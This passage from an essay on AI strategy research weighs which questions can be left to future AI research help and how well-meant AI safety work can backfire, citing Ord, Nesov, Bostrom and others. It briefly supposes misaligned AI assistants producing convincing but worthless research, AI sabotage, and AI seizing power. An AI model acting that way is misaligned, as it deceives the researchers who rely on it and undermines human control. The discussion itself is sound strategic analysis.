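3. Research done today may therefore be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless it is useful before that point or makes the AI help better or earlier.
4. So researchers should concentrate on decisions that people will have to make before the help arrives.

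The third step relies on diminishing returns. Suppose the value of an extra hour on a question is inversely proportional to the total work that people and machines will have done on it before anyone needs the answer. If AI systems add 100 times as much work as people have done so far, an extra hour today is worth about a hundredth of what it would be worth without them.

The three authors call the time before the help arrives the early period. They end it a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times its present level, which gives the new capacity time to produce something. Their eyeballed guess is that this will be five years after the post, in early 2031, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years (August 2027 to 2041).

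The end of the period depends on research capacity, so it could come before or after other big changes. If AI systems learn strategy late, people will have to handle many of those changes without their help. The authors acknowledge this, but generally expect AI progress to be continuous enough that small transformations come before the corresponding large ones.

In the formula used earlier, the case for punting depends on r, the chance that the answer would have come anyway. Suppose useful AI help arrives at a constant rate with a median wait of five years, independently of the decision point. If the median wait for the decision is three years, the help comes first about 38 per cent of the time. This rises to 75 per cent with a 15-year median and 90 per cent with a 45-year median. On these numbers, the foundation has little reason to punt the question of whether legislators will act, because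 it will probably have to choose its programme before the help arrives.

The calculation undervalues punting when advanced AI itself creates the decision. Nobody will have to decide how to share power with superintelligent agents until such agents are close, and by then AI systems will probably be good at many kinds of research. For questions like that, r could be much higher than it would be if the two dates were independent.

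### Which questions to keep

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob reverse the usual burden of proof for later questions. They argue that someone who wants to study how to govern space or align a superintelligence should start by assuming that the work can wait, then look for a specific reason why it can't. Even if the subject is important and few people work on it, that is not reason enough.

Most of the questions that advocates of deferral would still study now are about the next few years. These include which AI abilities will come first, which institutions will still matter, and whether AI could seize power or help someone stage a coup before superintelligence exists. Advocates also ask which checks and balances will stop working once AI does a large share of society's work. People need to know that before the checks fail, so that they can repair them in time.

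Researchers should also look far enough ahead to know what position people should want to be in when the early period ends and which early choices will be hard to reverse. The paper is sceptical of plans that start from the far future and reason backwards, because that reasoning has to pass through several periods that nobody can picture well.

| Area | Worth studying now | Can probably wait |
|---|---|---|
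| Law | Rules for weaker AI systems, and which functions of law people will still need | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| AI safety | Risks from early systems, and how to make those systems reliable enough to trust with later problems | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's |
| Coups | Nearer-term threats, and coalitions against later ones | Detailed defences against coups that need much stronger AI |
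| Space | Basic concepts, and some work on what might happen in the medium term | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |
| Deals with AI systems | Whether AI systems could make deals before people want to offer them | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned agent to accept a deal instead of sabotaging |
| AI welfare | Which systems might deserve moral concern, when, and which early norms might stick | Exactly how companies should respond to what models report about themselves |

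Some of these judgments rest on background views that the post doesn't defend. One commenter agreed that the AI welfare questions in the right-hand column could wait, but thought more of the subject was urgent than the post claims, because bad norms might become entrenched before anyone had studied the alternatives.

The authors make an exception for basic concepts, such as what kind of thing an AI system is when it is made up of many other systems and some people. AI systems may learn to do strategy research with existing concepts before they can invent better ones, in which case good concepts from today's researchers would stay useful for longer. Some of this theory may also have the serial depth that Ord described in 2014.

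Even for a question that can wait, the authors often recommend getting a first answer that takes little effort, partly in case they are wrong about what can wait. They think their approach suits a good part of the field's effort, but that other people should still follow their curiosity or think about the whole of the future.

### What a chance of redundancy does to the value of research

Vaintrob's post borrows Ord's idea of nearsightedness, and Ord replied to it on the EA Forum. He accepted that putting questions off makes sense when people are certain that later work will far outweigh their own, but he thought they would rarely be that certain.

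Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI systems do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50 per cent chance that they add nothing appreciable. They might add nothing because the rapid progress happens inside one company that ignores the question, because the work needs abilities that improve slowly, or because people need the answer sooner than expected. Research done today keeps less than a hundredth of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so on average it is worth about half as much as it would be without any prospect of AI help. If the chance of AI doing that much work is 90 per cent, today's research is worth about a tenth as much.

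A topic that loses half its value is often still the best choice. A lawyer who has spent ten years on space treaties may be more than twice as useful there as on any early question about AI, in which case she should carry on even if there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will make her work redundant. If the chance were 90 per cent, she would have to be about ten times as useful to justify carrying on. Ord therefore treated timing as one important factor in choosing what to work on, and objected to using it to rule topics out.

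How a whole field should divide its effort depends on how quickly returns diminish. Ord assumed logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same amount of value. Under that assumption, a topic with a 50 per cent chance of redundancy should get half as much effort as an equally important topic with no such chance, and a topic with a 90 per cent chance should get a tenth as much. With 30 researchers and two equally important topics, the split would be 20 and 10 in the first case, and about 27 and 3 in the second.

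If work on each of ten late topics had a 90 per cent chance of becoming redundant, the ten together would deserve as much effort as one equally important early topic. Ord concluded that this arithmetic justifies more than a brief first pass on late questions.

Ord warned that assuming either overwhelming help from AI or none might affect his result, and it does. Under logarithmic returns, AI systems that add only ten times the existing work reduce the value of an extra hour today to about an eleventh, because the total becomes eleven times as large. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of hundredfold help, a 30 per cent chance of tenfold help and a 20 per cent chance of none. Today's research is then worth about 23 per cent of its original value, compared with about 50 per cent in Ord's example. Someone who doubts that AI will do 100 times as much strategy research should still ask how likely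 it is to do ten times as much.

### Worlds without AI help

Cotton-Barratt agreed with Ord's mathematics but doubted it was the right way to look at the choice. If work on a late question matters only in worlds where AI help fails to arrive in time, researchers should imagine those worlds and ask what would be useful there, instead of applying a discount to the work they had already planned. A paper on sharing resources in space might have to be short and ready to use, because its readers would be officials with little time and no capable AI to advise them.

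The value of the work then depends on how likely those worlds are and how much difference a researcher can make in them. Cotton-Barratt thought they would probably go much worse than worlds with timely help, but this doesn't settle where an extra researcher makes more difference. He was unsure about that. Few other people might have studied the question, which would make each researcher count for more, or events might move so fast that nobody listened.

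The next table extends Ord's example to include this uncertainty. It shows the value of research today as a share of what it would be worth if nobody expected AI help.

| Chance that AI makes the work redundant | A third as much influence without AI help | Same influence | Three times as much influence without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 51% | 150% |
| 90% | 4% | 11% | 31% |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

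Uncertainty about influence can completely change whether a question can wait if the chance of redundancy is 50 per cent, but it hardly matters if the chance is 99 per cent. In that case, the question can wait under any of these assumptions, unless the best alternative is much less useful.

Cotton-Barratt also thought that chances above 90 per cent were often reasonable. If something like a technological singularity happens, AI will make enormous progress in many areas, and the easier things people eventually want to do will probably come before the far harder ones. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. He expected people to build AI tools for strategy before AI's most radical effects arrive, because the tools are an obvious thing to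 build and many people will want them.

The Moon example supports leaving questions to later researchers, since people in the eighteenth century could have contributed almost nothing to the Apollo programme. But it was easy to see that a Moon landing would need a great deal of engineering first. It is harder to say how much strategic understanding someone needs before seizing power with AI, or a country needs before deploying an army of autonomous weapons.

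Ord accepted in his reply that conditioning on worlds without AI help is technically correct. He found this easy to do within a project, by planning as if no good AI advice will arrive, but harder when choosing between projects. He still thought that few questions deserved more than a 90 per cent chance of AI help. People outside the AI companies might not have access to the tools, and the analysis might have to come early because others need time to absorb it. AI could also become excellent at engineering well before it becomes good at conceptual or philosophical work.

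Even if each of these problems is unlikely, the chance of avoiding all three can be below 90 per cent. For that chance to exceed 90 per cent when the three are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability below about 3.5 per cent. That seems too optimistic for most questions, especially on access, because companies already reserve some abilities for selected users. If the problems share a cause, such as a secretive company racing ahead, the risks overlap and each could be somewhat more likely without pushing the chance of avoiding all three below 90 per cent.

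Ord suggested that he and Cotton-Barratt were starting from different defaults. Cotton-Barratt pictured a world where AI help arrives in time and then considered exceptions, while Ord gave the exceptions more weight from the start. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks that AI systems improving their own successors probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He wants a portfolio of work that would hold up whether artificial general intelligence arrives next year or after 2040. A slower transition would weaken Cotton-Barratt's argument from a singularity, but it would also give people more time to build research tools and learn to use them before the hardest decisions.

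They agreed that people can make timely AI help more likely, for example by building the tools or arranging access for researchers outside the companies. Ord thought the case for this was, if anything, easier to see for someone who is unsure the help will come in time.

### Unfinished research as directions for AI systems

A researcher could also start a long project now and leave it for AI to finish. Vladimir Nesov argued for this in April 2025 in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. When capable AI researchers arrive, people will have to tell them what to work on. A half-developed research agenda gives people something specific to ask for. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about which problems matter.

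Nesov thought this applied especially to decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make choices. Humans might need decades to turn this work into practical safety methods. The argument applies less to interpretability, which examines what happens inside a model, or to AI control, which looks for safe ways to use models that people can't fully trust, because both may be useful soon. It applies even if powerful AI is a year away, since partial progress made during that year could improve the instructions the AI gets.

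Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, thought that short timelines reduced the usefulness of such research by "probably a factor of 10". Deep theory takes time away from governance and from work on the safety of existing systems. The current agendas might also point in the wrong direction, so giving them to future AI systems could entrench bad ideas. He suggested that less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or ways to check results, might do more good. He also noted that theorists have a motive to believe an argument that makes their work look relevant.

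The factor of ten is a guess, as is Ord's 90 per cent, which gives the same reduction. But a rough calculation supports part of the objection. If AI systems did research 100 times as fast as people, six months of human progress would save them less than two days. That is too little to justify the work, so nearly all of its value has to come from directing AI to a better problem than it would otherwise have chosen. A clear description of the problem, with a test that a solution would have to pass, could provide much of that value with far less work than a half-finished theory would take.

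Some of the work also helps people supervise what they hand over. A commenter on the punting post compared handing work to AI to hiring, which is easier for a job you know how to do well. The commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all or concentrate on making the handover go well, but added that doing a lot of strategy research might be among the best ways to prepare, because it produces examples for AI to learn from. This supports doing a few samples of later work well much more than it supports answering every later question.

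Nesov's argument assumes that someone will take up the unfinished agenda. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* pointed out that leaders of AI companies may decide what their AI researchers work on, so an agenda they don't respect might never get attention. Its supporters would then need to spend time building its credibility as well as developing its theory. They should also postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made that work much easier.

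Another commenter disagreed, because several companies have nearly equal models and outsiders could run the research themselves if just one of them sold access. Others replied that companies might stop selling their best models once these became too useful for cyberattacks, or might keep most of their computing power for their own research. If progress accelerated, a model 90 days behind the best one could trail it by as much as GPT-2 trailed GPT-4.

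OpenAI plans to limit Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, which partly fits what the pessimists expected. The restriction covers one dangerous ability, and companies still sell very capable general models. But a safety researcher who studies attacks could already be unable to get the relevant help.

AI research help might also be untrustworthy. One critic of Nesov objected that the AI systems people want as research assistants will be misaligned, so nobody could rely on their alignment work. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors list a related early problem, that AI might bury researchers in work that looks convincing but is worthless. Researchers therefore need ways of checking AI-written research before AI starts writing it.

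### What can't wait

A bolder case for deferral holds that alignment, getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, is the only AI problem worth preparing for. On this view, a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and the other problems won't matter, while people can ask an aligned one to solve them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) reply to this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they imagine AI compressing a century of technological progress into a decade.

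They accept punting in many cases. If AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, more money for current methods helps only until better ones arrive. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technology that shapes human preferences, although they want a few people to develop expertise in each. But they think several kinds of work have to start before superintelligence exists.

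- Some problems come too early. AI could distort public debate before anyone can use it to govern that distortion competently. People could also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company, and a later superintelligence would be no remedy if they controlled it.
- Precedents may last. Governments are now settling norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later.
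- People and institutions are slow. Treaties take years, and so does teaching future leaders what they need to know. Terms of office also last years, so people who gain power early may still hold it during the fastest changes.
- Influence can disappear. Machine learning researchers could refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but this threat will lose most of its force once AI does their jobs.
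- Somebody has to prepare the help itself. Governments need secure systems, procurement rules that allow officials to use them, and officials who trust good advice. Companies have to decide whether AI advisers will challenge a politician or flatter him, and who will have access to them.

Much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's list is direct action. Reforming procurement rules requires little further research, but writing a rule for how an AI should respond to an unlawful order from a president takes a good deal of thought first. The list therefore supports early political work as much as it supports research, and the research it supports is mainly about what to ask for.

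Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of everything. This holds if each extra share is worth less than the one before.

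Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a share is proportional to its square root. A country with an even chance of winning everything would then accept any guaranteed share above 25 per cent. If both countries have even chances, their minimum demands add up to 50 per cent, leaving half to bargain over. If one country has a 90 per cent chance, it demands at least 81 per cent and the other at least 1 per cent, leaving only 18 per cent. When the winner is certain, nothing is left to bargain over. Even at the start, such a deal would work only if the winner had to keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments are very hard to make.

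They seem to contradict the punting post on space. They expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, based largely on correspondence with senior international civil servants, and note that the last significant agreement lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob put the division of galaxies among the questions that can wait. Both could be right, because a treaty could require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System without deciding who owns what there. Negotiators need the wording for that clause soon, but the ownership rules can wait for better advisers.

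### Thinking time and fixed lead times

Strategy research is almost entirely thinking, so it is unusually suitable to leave to later, AI-assisted researchers. One commenter on the post warned that other preparations, such as biological monitoring and defence, need more than thought and may include delays that AI can't remove. A network that looks for new pathogens in sewage, for instance, needs sampling sites, laboratories, trained staff and months of ordinary readings so that people can recognise an unusual one.

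The next table uses invented durations to show the difference. It assumes that AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and leaves everything else unchanged. The last column gives the chance of finishing before people need the result if work starts only when the help arrives. It assumes that the need arises at a constant rate, with a median wait of two years from then.

| Project | Thinking | Building, negotiating or waiting | Time needed with AI help | Chance of finishing in time |
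|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy paper | 1 year | none | 4 days | over 99% |
| Pathogen monitoring network | 6 months | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 42% |
| International treaty | 1 year | 4 years | 4 years | 25% |

AI might also shorten negotiations or find cheaper ways to detect pathogens, in which case the last two figures are too low. The first is probably too high, because people still have to accept a finished paper's conclusions. If officials needed a year to do so, the chance would be about 71 per cent, which is one reason Ord thought the analysis might have to come earlier than expected.

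Data that accumulate slowly have fixed lead times too. In the discussion of Nesov's post, a commenter mentioned research on ageing, where some people think human work is pointless because AI will solve the problem. Much of that research measures the same people over many years, and no later AI can go back and take measurements that nobody took. The same applies to records of AI accidents, or of how much time AI saves employees at AI companies.

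A question that needs only thought may still be urgent if a slow preparation depends on the answer. Deciding which pathogens a monitoring network should look for takes no equipment, but the network's designers need the answer before they buy any. If the network takes 2.5 years to build and people may need it in four, that question has to be answered within 18 months, long before the authors' central guess for the end of the early period. Deciding which questions to leave for later therefore requires a rough estimate of how long each defence would take to build.

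## The risk of backfire from an immature strategy

People who worry about backfire think nobody yet understands AI risk well enough to tell which well-meant work will make it worse. They would avoid large or permanent steps until somebody does.

Suppose that in world Y, where legislators won't act, the campaign does harm as soon as it starts, perhaps by permanently turning a political party against AI safety, and that moving the money later doesn't undo this. The foundation then has a reason to begin with the safety tools, which harm nobody, and switch to the campaign if a study points to world X. The next table shows how large the harm must be for this order to be better, on the scale where a successful campaign scores 100. It assumes a perfect study, free switching and a three-year median wait for the decision point.

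| Length of study | Harm above which the foundation should start with the tools |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 year | 14 |
| 3 years | 35 |
| No study | 70 |

With a three-month study, even a small harm from the campaign justifies starting with the tools, because the foundation risks little by running its second choice for three months. Without a study, it would be giving up the campaign for good. With a one-year study, starting with the tools is worth about 80, compared with 73 for spending nothing until the study reports.

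### Crucial considerations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes a hiker with a map and compass who is working out how much water to pour out to walk faster. The hiker then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the calculation about water no longer matters. A crucial consideration is a fact or argument like this that would overturn a plan rather than adjust it.

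Such considerations can come one after another and keep reversing the conclusion. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology.

1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine and clean energy.
2. Don't, because terrorists could use it to make weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because someone will develop it anyway and responsible people should get there first.
4. Don't, because responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare.
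5. Fund it, because nobody prepares seriously until a big project exists, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish.
6. Don't, because superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round, so superintelligence should come first.
7. Don't oppose it either, because the scientists would resent the opposition and stop listening to advice about safeguards.

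Each step is sensible, and people who stopped at different steps would campaign against one another. Bostrom saw no reason to think the seventh step was the last.

He advised against hasty steps, especially irrevocable ones, though he did not conclude that nobody should act. He favoured more analysis and building society's capacity to think about such questions. He also suggested that people should change their estimates by less than a surprising new argument first seems to warrant, since another one may follow.

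A simple calculation supports this last piece of advice. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if its direction is right and −100 if it is wrong, and three undiscovered considerations each have a 10 per cent chance of reversing the direction. The plan then has about a 76 per cent chance of being right, and its expected value falls from 100 to 51. It is still worth carrying out, but it may be worse than a less ambitious plan that few arguments could reverse. Its expected value becomes negative only if some undiscovered considerations are more likely than not to reverse its direction.

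### When one group is enough

A different danger arises when several groups can each take the same step alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want the common good but sometimes misjudge it. A harmful step then happens if even one group mistakenly judges it good. If each of N groups has an independent chance p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one takes the step is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

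| Groups able to act | Chance that someone takes the harmful step, if p is 20% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

This can happen even if none of the groups is selfish or reckless. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, did so, and they became one of the country's most hated pests.

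Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. Groups can share their evidence, or vote and follow the result. If five groups that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time take a majority vote, the chance of a mistaken decision falls from 67 per cent to about 6. A group that can't talk to the others can ask what it would believe if it were the only one in favour. Suppose the step is equally likely to be good or harmful, and one group in five thinks it good. That group should put the chance that the step is good at 80 per cent before it learns what the others think, and at under 2 per cent once it knows that the other four disagree.

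These figures assume that groups make mistakes independently. AI safety groups often read the same arguments and know the same people, so their mistakes probably coincide. This makes it less likely that only one group is wrong, but it also makes agreement among them weaker evidence than it looks.

When every party has to agree, the problem is reversed. If five countries must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 20 per cent chance of rejecting it, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one blocks it.

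The usual objection comes from history, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the record may not support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. These answers are a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but they leave open how far AI groups today need restraining.

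### Speeding up the race

The best-known charge of backfire in AI is that people who feared the technology helped to create the companies building it. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) gives the history. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the organisation that later became MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference on the subject, and months later they co-founded OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Four years later a group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, citing safety as their reason.

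Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether raising awareness might inspire people to build the technology they feared. He writes that both thought it entirely plausible and that neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk.

The history is good evidence that people worried about AI supplied the companies with money, ideas and staff. It is weaker evidence that advanced AI will arrive sooner as a result, because that depends on what Google, Microsoft and others would have done without them. The history also fits the unilateralist's curse, since people who thought a new AI company was a bad idea didn't found one. The founders' reasoning resembles the third step of the nanotechnology argument, and the fourth step may apply to it too.

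In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020 as a way to make models do what people want, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work against arguments that it had done more harm than good, though he didn't think RLHF research was automatically beneficial.

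In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a critic claimed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked almost as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought people would soon have noticed how capable the models were.

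Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200–500 billion in 2023, so his $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano then guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16. In the foundation's model, a one-year study has a 79 per cent chance of arriving in time. Bringing the decision point forward by four weeks would cut that to 78 per cent, and by 16 weeks to 74 per cent.

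Later events gave the critic some support. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess. RLHF also became a key part of training GPT-4 and Claude, so it was commercially important, but companies might have had it without Christiano. Christiano thought the better argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all.

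Landau-Taylor expects the next mistake to involve governments. He argues that if campaigners convince Washington that AI will decide humanity's future, the government will develop AI for the military instead of restraining it. One commenter on *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* answered that governments can speed up safety work far more than they can speed up AI itself, since the world spends about $0.1 billion a year on safety and $200 billion on AI. On those figures, $10 billion split equally between the two would multiply safety spending by 51 and raise AI spending by 2.5 per cent. The reply is convincing only if governments would split the money roughly that way, and a military programme probably wouldn't.

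### Aiming at the wrong problem

Christiano also said he had wrongly expected debate and decomposition, which help people judge AI answers by having models argue or break up tasks, to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. His estimate of the necessary size was off by a factor of about 100. Most of the work that followed RLHF succeeded only with models more advanced than GPT-3, so he thought the best argument against the value of his early work was that people could have waited and studied something else meanwhile. The nearsightedness Ord describes would lead to errors like this one. The loss was mainly several years of skilled work, which is serious for a small field but isn't the same as making AI more dangerous.

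Landau-Taylor thinks that campaigns to slow AI have the wrong target. He believes American institutions are getting less competent, so a delay of five or ten years would leave decisions about AI to less competent institutions than today's. He would rather improve governments, universities and companies in general, which would help whenever AI arrives.

Several critics answered that they want extra time for technical AI safety work, and that technical progress accumulates even while governments decline. A commenter on the EA Forum post about *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* added that slower development would leave more time to respond to accidents. But one critic doubted that researchers would solve the technical problem in a hundred years. Whether a delay helps therefore depends on how fast safety research advances compared with how fast institutions decline, and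 neither side measured either rate.

### Rules that stop fitting

Several governments have tied AI rules to the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order issued in October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

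Training computation was sensible to regulate because companies can estimate it in advance and it had been a good guide to a model's abilities. But companies have since improved models by letting them do more inference, the computation a model performs while answering. Two systems with the same training can now differ greatly in ability, so a rule based on training computation may miss the more dangerous one. Ord discusses this change in his February 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

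This is a fairly weak case of backfire. The European Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it, and the American rule lasted less than fifteen months. The threshold became a worse guide but did little visible damage. It would do more damage if legislators considered the problem solved and did not revisit it.

Export controls could do greater damage. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Ord worries in *Broad Timelines* that by 2035 the controls may have given China a reason to build its own chip industry and thirteen years to do it. He says the White House considered this danger but was focused on shorter timelines. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise warns in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that the controls would be counterproductive if AI develops slowly.

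Whether the policy helps or harms could therefore depend on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose the controls do as much good if it arrives before 2035 as they do harm if it arrives later. On Ord's timelines, which have a median of 2038, the controls do more harm than good in expectation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts about 63 per cent on AI matching top human experts before the next presidential term ends in January 2033. On his timelines, the controls do more good than harm.

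Defenders dispute the equal weights. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* argued that such policies come too late if timelines are short and miss the point if they are long. Commenters replied that restrictions on AI chips affect AI systems within one or two years, that China was unlikely to catch up substantially before 2035, and that an advantage gained before then might last. The author accepted that export controls probably do matter. This answers the claim that the controls do nothing, but it largely fails to address Ord's worry about the late 2030s.

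### When a named date passes

Advocates who name a year for transformative AI will probably be wrong even if their forecast is good. The most likely single year in Kokotajlo's forecast is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that AI will reach his threshold by then, so an advocate who announced 2028 would have a 73 per cent chance of seeing the year pass without it. Announcing the median year, 2030, would still carry a 50 per cent risk. To cut the risk to 10 per cent, an advocate would have to name a year after 2050, which would be unlikely to persuade a minister to act now.

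Ord expects this to happen to *AI 2027*. Its authors meant it to illustrate one early possibility, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. He thinks that when 2027 passes quietly, some people will dismiss them and perhaps everyone who shares their concerns. If the concern itself loses credibility, advocates who never named a date will suffer too.

There is little evidence of lasting damage so far, because the predicted year hasn't come yet. Landau-Taylor compares people with short timelines to early Christians who expected the Second Coming in their own lifetimes, and critics might make the same comparison if the date is missed. One commenter answered that defences against asteroids are worth building even if nobody knows when an asteroid will hit. That is a sound reason for acting under uncertainty, but people who gave a range of dates from the start can defend it much more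 easily.

### Provoking opposition

In the seventh step of Bostrom's nanotechnology argument, a small group can do little to change national funding but can alienate the scientists who would otherwise accept its advice. A campaign against AI developers runs a similar risk. If it has little chance of stopping them, its main effect may be to lose their cooperation on safeguards.

A frequently cited AI example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which was reversed within days. Landau-Taylor describes it as a failed attempt by people worried about AI, and the commenter on the EA Forum called it "terribly executed" and listed it among the movement's errors. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it, so the case may be more about corporate governance than AI safety. It is still evidence that people who try to restrain a company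 can end up with less influence than before.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that Landau-Taylor exaggerates how much policy groups focus on slowing AI. Many of them ask for more openness about how companies develop AI or for more safety research, which could be useful whether or not AI slows down. Companies have less reason to oppose these requests, although they can resist disclosure too.

### Waiting for the dust to settle

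The risks of early action may be a reason to save money, keep options open and act once AI has changed the world. In July 2025 Clatterbuck and arvomm, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined this argument as it applies to causes such as animal welfare and global health. Supporters of waiting say AI will change which problems are urgent, what is politically possible and what each project costs, so plans made now will be obsolete.

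Clatterbuck and arvomm reply first that more information is nearly always coming, so the same reasoning could justify waiting before almost any decision. Uncertainty is greater with AI, but people still have to judge each project separately. Some of what we know now will also remain true after the change. AI may transform the poultry industry, for example, but it probably won't change whether chickens can suffer.

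They also warn that a cause loses its experts when work stops, leaving nobody to resume it once conditions stabilize. The argument counts against early work on AI as much as against other work, since the technology and the laws around it will change too.

They also reply, less convincingly, that if people have no idea whether AI will help or hinder their project, the possibilities may cancel out and leave the current plan as the best guess. This works if the possible gains and losses are about equally large. But a plan that could do permanent harm in one future and only modest good in another has a negative expected value even if both futures are equally likely.

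A commenter proposed a milder position, that AI reduces the value of other work by perhaps 50 to 90 per cent. Clatterbuck objected to any general discount because AI could also make some work more valuable. Making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons is only moderately useful while few people know how to make them, but becomes much more useful if AI supplies the knowledge.

The history of nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt that one technology will make everything else irrelevant. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, nuclear weapons would lead to the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter.

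### Holding back can backfire too

Fear of backfire has sometimes caused harm. According to commenters on Landau-Taylor's essay, worries about military use kept many people concerned about AI away from governments until about 2022. One commenter wished the movement had not had these worries, because it might then have tried something better. Avoiding governments left the movement working through Silicon Valley, an approach Landau-Taylor blames for speeding up AI.

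*Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong* describes the common mistake of treating "we don't know" as permission to change nothing. Ord compares a government that waits for certainty about AI to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events happen, when only blunt and hurried responses will be left.

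More research isn't always the safe choice either, because publishing a finding can be dangerous. In the 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it, believing that secrecy fuelled the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think that four governments knew the secret by then and that all had kept it. The unilateralist's curse applies to publishing because a single author can make a finding public. Landau-Taylor's history suggests that even warnings about AI can draw attention to how powerful it might be.

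A funder can draw some practical tests from these cases and apply them to a study or a decision to wait, as well as to a campaign.

- **Can anyone undo it?** Publishing a dangerous method fails this test, and so does missing a treaty conference that nobody will hold again.
- **Who else could have done it, and why didn't they?** Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act may be biased, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the means. Someone planning a new AI company on safety grounds should therefore ask people who decided against founding one.
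- **Does it still look good on a different timeline?** A policy that helps if transformative AI arrives in 2028 and does harm if it arrives in 2040 needs a review date between the two.
- **Who might react, and how?** Before a campaign starts, somebody should ask a few likely opponents, in private, what they would do about it.
- **Who could misuse the findings?** After two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen such papers and seek outside advice. In 1974 American microbiologists went further and stopped certain genetic experiments until they could discuss the dangers together. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines, so the pause lasted less than a year.

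## How much time is left, and whether slow projects still pay

Testing a policy against different timelines requires some idea of which ones are likely. Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive are also the main evidence for estimating p, the chance that an answer arrives in time. They therefore help determine whether a project lasting several years is still worth starting.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

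Forecasters mean different things by advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses three milestones.

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
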